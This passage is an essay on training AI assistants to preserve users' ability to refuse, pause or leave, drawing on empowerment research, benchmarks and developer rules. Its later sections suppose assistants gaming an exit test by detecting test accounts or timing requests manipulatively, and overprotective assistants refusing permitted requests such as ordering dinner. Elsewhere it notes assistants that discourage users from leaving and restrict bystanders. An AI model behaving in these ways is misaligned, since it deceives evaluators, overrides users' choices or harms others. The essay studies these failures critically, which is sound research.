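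The fourth condition answers the objection, provided that the person who can release her has no stake in the rule and she can reach them alone. Her husband does not qualify. An independent person only has to hear from her, in private, that she wants the rule to stop, and doesn't have to prove what she really wanted when she made it. The assistant must also not tell her husband that she asked.

This won't help a woman who is too frightened to ask, or whose husband reads all her messages, so assistants should probably refuse to enforce any lock on whom a person may see or speak to. Someone who sincerely wants quieter evenings loses little, because they can still turn down invitations one at a time. Refusing locks on money as well would be a mistake, because some of the women in the Philippines seem to have used them to keep their savings from their husbands.

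## Training assistants to keep the user's options open

A company can forbid its assistant to isolate people from their friends, but it can't write a rule for every small way of making refusal difficult, so it would help if training favoured assistants that people can refuse. Ordinary training doesn't do this reliably. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless sometimes prefers disempowering answers, and a company that rewards its assistant for retaining users may teach it to discourage them from leaving. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure a person's freedom of action numerically, so that assistants can be trained to increase it.

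### Empowerment in bits

The number they mostly use is empowerment, a measure of how much a person's own actions can change what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. If *A* is a sequence of actions and *S* is the state of the world afterwards, then:

empowerment = the greatest possible value of I(*A*; *S*)

I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

I(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information between the actions and the resulting state. H(*S*) is an observer's uncertainty about the resulting state, and H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the person did. The difference is the part of the outcome that depends on the person. "Greatest possible" means the highest value across every way the person might choose among her actions. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

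If every action has a certain outcome, nothing remains uncertain once we know the action, so H(*S* | *A*) is zero. H(*S*) is greatest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and for *N* states it then equals the base-2 logarithm of *N*:

empowerment = log₂ *N*

Someone who can bring about eight different states has 3 bits, and each doubling of the number of states adds one more.

The full definition is more useful when actions don't work reliably. Suppose Ana tells her assistant to accept or decline an invitation. If it always does as she asks, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If it sends the opposite reply a tenth of the time, she has about 0.53 bits. If it sends the opposite reply half the time, she has none. She still sometimes ends up at the pub and sometimes at home, but her instruction no longer affects which. If it sent the opposite reply every time, she could learn to say no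 when she meant yes and would be back to 1 bit, because empowerment measures her control over the outcome, which isn't quite the same as whether the assistant obeys her.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) brought this idea to assistance in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment". They add the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward:

total reward = ordinary reward + *c* × the person's empowerment

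The ordinary reward covers things like not bumping into walls, and *c* sets how much empowerment counts. The assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. For example, if heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can carry the person through or clear a path. Du and colleagues wanted the robot to clear the path, so that the person could go wherever they liked.

In their first experiment, a simulated person stood on a grid, surrounded by blocks too heavy for the person to move. A robot could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. One version of the robot guessed the goal from the person's movements. When it had two candidate goals, one of them correct, it always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. It succeeded 55% of the time when neither candidate was correct, and 50% of the time when it treated every square as a possible goal. It usually failed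 by putting a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood next to the block, which gave the robot no further clues, and neither made any progress.

The robot that raised empowerment succeeded every time, but the person took 4.8 steps. Du and colleagues also tried a rough version of the method with real people playing a difficult spacecraft-landing game. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and players landed it more often.

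An assistant that guesses Ana's goals might conclude that she wants a quiet Thursday and decline the drinks. One that raises her empowerment would have a reason to keep the evening free and the invitation open until she decided. This is slower when the guess would have been right, but it keeps a wrong guess from removing her chance to correct it.

### Completing only the obvious

Nobody can list every state Ana's life might reach, so applying empowerment to language models requires a shortcut. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents one for assistants that complete a programmer's code. Such assistants often write a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write what the programmer would obviously have written anyway and to stop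 when the programmer has a real choice to make.

It works on finished programs, so nobody has to rate any suggestions:

1. Pick a random point in a program.
2. Have a language model estimate how likely the text after that point was, one small piece at a time, and multiply the probabilities together.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce that stretch and then stop.

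This relates to empowerment because a person's next action can't carry more information about the future than there was uncertainty about the action. If the next line of code was easy to predict, the programmer gains little control by typing it.

Suppose Ana starts a reply to her friend, and the model is 90% sure that she will write "Thanks for asking me. I". The next word is equally likely to be "can" or "can't", so including it lowers the combined probability to 45%. The main simulated tests used a threshold of about 80%, at which the assistant would stop before that word and leave the decision to her. The study with real programmers used a threshold of only 6.25%. An assistant trained with that threshold might well accept or decline the invitation for her, so a setting that suits code could be far too low for messages to friends.

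Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant on solutions to 4,138 programming problems, written by another AI model. In tests on 554 new problems, with an AI model playing the programmer, Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% compared with training on the same programs without this stopping rule. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use the Empower assistant than an untrained one that could write only short suggestions.

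| Average in the study with people | Empower | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters per suggestion | 44 | 82 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

By these figures, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, and Empower's were probably much shorter. People preferred Empower, which did less for them. But the two assistants differed in both their training and how much they wrote, so the study can't show how much of the preference came from stopping at the right places. It also didn't test whether people programmed better afterwards.

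Applying this to daily life raises a more serious difficulty. Like most recent work, Ellis and colleagues use *effective* empowerment, which measures how much a person's actual behaviour affects what follows, whereas the original definition considers everything the person could do. If Ana has declined Thursday drinks for three years, her next refusal is very predictable, so an assistant trained this way would learn to write it for her. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that automatically take any action the user would predictably have taken. This would be excellent for paying the electricity bill, but it would make Ana's habit of declining drinks harder to change, because the agent would keep declining for her.

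People have usually never used their exit options. Effective empowerment gives almost no weight to unused options, so the older definition, though harder to compute, comes closer to measuring a person's ability to refuse.

### Counting options after the assistant has gone

Even the older definition can favour dependence if we apply it while the assistant is still working. Suppose Ana's assistant can run her week in two ways. Under plan A, it keeps her passwords where she can find them, and she still cooks several nights a week. Under plan B, it does everything itself, including ordering every meal and paying every bill. On Friday, Ana cares whether she cooks, pays a bill, sees a friend and gets to the dentist. If the company withdraws the assistant after plan A, she can still decide all four, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible outcomes. After plan B, she has forgotten how to cook and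 can't find her passwords, so she can decide only about the friend and the dentist, which gives 2 × 2 = 4.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved each week | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Outcomes within reach while the assistant works | 32 (5 bits) | 64 (6 bits) |
| Outcomes within reach if the company withdraws it | 16 (4 bits) | 4 (2 bits) |

With the assistant present, plan B looks better on every count. It saves more time, and Ana can do more with an assistant that handles everything. Training on the second row of the table would therefore lead to plan B and ignore the 2 bits in the last row. To protect a person's ability to leave, we have to measure her options with the assistant gone. This argument is an inference from the definition of empowerment. Du and Ellis don't make it, and their experiments didn't test it.

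"Gone" should mean that only this assistant has gone, and everything else is still available, including its rivals. One could otherwise object that most people can also do much less without electricity, yet nobody thinks they should practise living without it. If Ana's washing machine breaks, she can use a launderette tonight and buy another machine on Saturday. Similarly, if another assistant could take over within a day, plan B would leave her nearly as free as plan A. The result therefore depends on how long she has to adjust. She couldn't relearn to cook or find her passwords in one evening, but she probably could in two months.

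A company could use the last row in two ways. It could add the bits to the assistant's reward, in which case plan A gets the higher reward if each bit is worth more than an hour a week. Or it could set a minimum, such as the number of options Ana had before she started. The minimum seems better, because if the company only adds bits to the reward, a large enough saving of time can always outweigh the loss of her last options.

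Counting outcomes also requires deciding which ones to include. A choice among sixteen soups adds up to 4 bits, as do the four decisions about Friday, but the soups would matter much only to someone with as few choices as Raz's man in the pit. And an outcome is hardly within Rosa's reach if it leaves her unable to pay the rent, so she may have fewer bits than Marcus under the same plan. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure of human power based on the many goals that people might conceivably pursue. An AI system that pursued this objective would tend to offer people a large but not overwhelming number of options, and to consider carefully whether to offer harmful ones. A friend would be sensible to do the same, but this approach gives the system considerable influence over what a person may choose. It also requires an accurate model of how the world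 works, which the paper leaves to others.

### People other than the user

An assistant that gives its user more options may leave someone else with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this on small simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. They trained the assistant either to raise the user's empowerment or to guess the user's goal, and never rewarded it for hurting the bystander. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant acting at random, in 100 layouts for each row.

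| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to guess the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In others, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. The assistant that guessed goals repeatedly froze the bystander, perhaps because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. The assistant that raised empowerment already expected the bystander to wander, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

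These figures depend on the comparison with a random assistant. A random assistant would sometimes free the trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the box alone counts as taking something away from the bystander. Nozick had the same trouble with baselines. Whether leaving the box alone is harm or just a failure to help depends on what the bystander had a right to expect.

An assistant trained to keep its user's options open may restrict other people in the household. Suppose Martin, who kept his wife Joan's bank card so that she couldn't buy sweets, sets up a planning assistant for her but registers it in his own name. It plans her meals, manages the shared car and sees her messages. Because the assistant treats Martin as the user, it might book the car for him whenever he could need it, leave her card blocked because unblocking it doesn't help him, and cancel her grocery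 orders because they upset his meal plan. It could do all this without Martin asking. If he did want to control her, the assistant would count making her obey as one of his options.

Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant on the sum of the two people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this left the bystander better off in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum can also rise while one person loses empowerment. If Martin's goes from 3 bits to 6 and Joan's from 4 to 2, the total rises from 7 to 8.

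A minimum for each person would prevent that. It would also help to define the user as the person whose day the assistant arranges, regardless of who opened the account or pays for it. Joan could then pause the assistant without asking Martin, and he could do the same for his own part of the plan.

### Scoring each answer

Another approach is to judge what the assistant says, one answer at a time. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, a paper from April, built a system for emotional support that writes five possible replies, scores each one and sends the best. Four small models rate every reply from 1 to 5, and the system combines their ratings:

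score = 1.00 × autonomy − 1.00 × dependence − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × support

Suppose Ana says she may skip the plan tonight. A reply that urges her to stick with it and warns that she'll otherwise regret it tomorrow might get 2 for autonomy, 4 for dependence, 3 for coercion and 4 for support, for a total of −4.35. The reply "Fine, I've cancelled dinner. Shall I leave tomorrow as it is?" might get 4, 2, 1 and 3 on the same measures, for a total of 1.80. Under these weights, it takes more than three and a half extra points of support to offset one point of coercion, so a supportive reply can almost never make up for being coercive.

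The system also estimates how vulnerable the user is and writes one of the five replies more cautiously when that estimate is high. Manir and Oates tested it on 200 invented conversations, which included users who kept asking for reassurance and assistants that were too protective.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.16 |
| Cautious reply only, with no choosing | −0.15 |
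| Trained on pairs of replies ranked by the score | 0.34 |
| Best of five replies | 0.41 |

About four-fifths of the gain from choosing the best of five replies came from reduced coercion, although the average coercion rating fell only from 2.05 to 1.89. Support hardly changed, so the replies did not become colder.

The evidence is thin, though. The same four models chose the replies and scored them, so the system may only have learned to write replies that those models score highly. One person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's in 14, which could easily be chance. Manir and Oates chose the weights by hand, and they haven't tested the full system on real conversations.

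The formula could also reward pressure that is worded politely. "It's entirely your decision, but you'll lose your bonus" might score high enough on autonomy to hide the pressure. The formula can also score only what the assistant writes, so an assistant could score well on every message while holding the only copy of Ana's medical notes.

### What developers' own rules ask for

Companies also write down how their models should behave and train the models on those documents. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's choices about their own lives, including choices Claude wouldn't make. Under the constitution, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude doesn't have to teach coding to someone who only wants working code. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it and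 also help them find support elsewhere. Claude should not manipulate people, and if it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

Businesses that build products on Claude are bound by some of these rules. They may limit what Claude does, but they may not use it against users through false urgency or threats. Claude should also always tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

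The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users to pursue its own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts. It also discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. An agent that acts by itself must keep to a scope agreed with the user, which covers what it may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. Every scope needs an end point, after which the agent stops unless someone renews the scope.

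Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment, which can adapt to unforeseen cases. But "would endorse on reflection" is a difficult test to apply to someone like Ana, who may endorse the arrangement because she has forgotten the alternatives. OpenAI's end point is easier for an outsider to check. It would also change stage two considerably, because the assistant's permission to act would expire unless Ana renewed it. She might renew it without reading, as people accept cookies, but if she did nothing, the assistant would stop.

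Both documents mainly govern the model. Whether Ana can export her records or cancel in two clicks depends on the product the company builds around it, however well the model behaves.

### What existing benchmarks measure

Researchers can check from outside whether models behave as these rules intend. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 invented requests for each. The table gives the average scores.

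| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respecting the user's unusual values | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | 40% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% |
| Encouraging learning | 34% |
| Keeping social boundaries | 33% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24% |

A model starts each request with ten points, and an AI judge deducts some for every fault on a list. In the learning test, for instance, a student asks the model to help without giving the answer. The judge deducts seven points if the model gives the answer and four if it fails to ask guiding questions. When 468 people scored a sample of the responses, the AI judge agreed with their average more closely than they agreed with one another.

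Models that did well on one behaviour could do badly on another. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values, such as a strong preference for palindromes over money. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while the newer Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

Some of the tests penalise a model for doing what the user asked, including the decision tests, in which the user begs the model to choose and promises to follow its answer. It is reasonable to want models to hold back when someone asks whether to quit a job, but a user who has thought about it for months and wants a blunt opinion may feel patronised. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people will disagree about such cases and warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

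Each of those requests is a single message. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland et al., 2026) uses conversations of up to six turns, in which an AI model plays a user who keeps pushing. It covers ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 69% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53%. These figures were 56% and 44% for agency and purpose, and 46% and 16% for learning.

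In one conversation, a user was choosing between a dull, stable job and a better one far from family. GPT-5.6 Terra first laid out the considerations. After the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer". When challenged, it admitted that it had been too certain. Someone who read only the last message would have missed these shifts.

Models avoided encouraging users to come back or keep talking in only 1.7% of conversations, the result most relevant to whether users feel free to leave. An offer to continue isn't sinister by itself, but an assistant that makes one in nearly every conversation has not learned to let users leave.

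These figures don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Archiwaranguprok and colleagues designed the conversations to provoke them. When outside experts reviewed a sample, their majority verdict matched the AI judge's in 83% of cases, and they agreed least about what counts as supporting learning. The models may also have detected that they were being tested. All ten models ran without the memory, settings and connected accounts of a finished product, which create most of the obstacles to leaving.

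### A test of leaving

Neither benchmark measures what happens when a person tries to stop using an assistant. A better test would recruit people who have used one for at least six months and randomly assign them to refuse, pause, switch or leave.

| Task | What users do | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Decline one action in each area the assistant covers | Whether the action stopped in time, whether the assistant asked again within a month, and any money lost |
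| Pause | Turn the assistant off for two weeks | Hours of extra work, missed bills and appointments, and which of their usual activities they managed |
| Switch | Move to a rival | Records that arrived intact, time spent reconnecting accounts, and mistakes in the first month |
| Leave | Cancel and use no replacement for three months | Time taken to cancel, attempts to change their mind, later charges, and what they could do by the end |

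For each task, the researchers would calculate the cost of refusal and compare it with the money the person has left after paying for essentials, as with Marcus and Rosa. A comparison group would carry on as usual, because people sometimes miss bills even with an assistant.

The results would depend heavily on how the researchers count people who give up. Suppose 100 people try to leave their assistant, 80 manage it in 20 minutes and the other 20 give up after two hours. A company could truthfully advertise an average cancellation time of 20 minutes for those who left, so the report should lead with the 20 people who gave up. The researchers should also account for people who refuse to take part, since those who most fear losing their assistant are the least likely to volunteer. Some might agree if a helper guaranteed that their rent and medicine would be paid for, and the researchers should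 ask the rest why they declined.

Some of these tests could run automatically. Before every new release, a simulated user could refuse and cancel a thousand times, and send the same person's records to three rival services. Researchers have already used simulated users to test how companion apps respond to goodbyes. The pause and the three months without a replacement need real people, because a simulated user can't lose cooking skills or touch with friends.

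It may eventually be possible to estimate the lost options in bits. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) describes a way to estimate effective empowerment from written records of what an agent saw and did. The method treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as the same state, so it doesn't count differences in wording as differences in outcome. In small games where the true value could be calculated, the estimates followed it closely.

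They measured AI agents, not people. Effective empowerment also can't detect an option that someone has never tried, though asking people to try the options would partly solve this. The method also identifies the moments when an action matters most. If it worked for people, an assistant could ask Ana about those moments and spare her the other 35 or so approvals a day.

### The price in helpfulness

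Keeping options open usually takes time. Plan A takes Ana two hours a week more than plan B, or 104 hours a year, and she may never need the options it preserves. In Du and colleagues' grid, the person reached the goal every time but took nearly twice as many steps as with an assistant that guessed the goal correctly. Ding and colleagues propose that agents learn when to act alone, when to ask and when to return knowledge to the person, which could reduce the extra time. Ana has good reason to keep answering her friends but little reason to keep up her skill at comparing electricity tariffs, which she could relearn in an afternoon.

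Keeping the user's options open doesn't always make an assistant less helpful. Programmers preferred the assistant that wrote less, partly because they spent less time deleting its mistakes. But over a few years, most people would probably notice the hours plan B saved before they noticed the options it removed. A company that chose plan A for everyone might lose customers to one that didn't. Publishing exit test results beside the hours saved would let people compare them, and regulators could set minimum results for the things that are hardest to recover, such as medical records and contacts.

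### Passing the test without respecting the user

An assistant trained to score well on exit might learn to do so without keeping the user's options open. It could fill Ana's week with trivial choices, or make cancelling easy only for accounts that look like test accounts. It could tell her that everything is up to her while asking at the hour when she finds it hardest to say no. Independent testers can make this more difficult by using real accounts, changing the list of outcomes and keeping it secret, but they can't rule it out, especially if models can detect tests.

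An assistant trained to keep a user's options open could fail more subtly by protecting them against her wishes. If it had to preserve her cooking skills, it might refuse to order dinner on Tuesdays, imposing someone else's idea of what is good for her. It might also refuse to block her large purchases until January, even at her request, because the block would limit what she can do. Training should therefore require the assistant, at a minimum, to protect her ability to end the arrangement and recover what she handed over. She should be free to let a skill go if she knows what it would take to get it back.

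People also don't have to keep as many options as possible. They marry, specialise, move to small towns and delete accounts, all of which rule out other things they could have done. If Ana decided to give up the cello and sell it, an assistant that respected her would post the advertisement, even though the sale would leave her with fewer options. Training the assistant only to maximise her options would give it a reason to delay.
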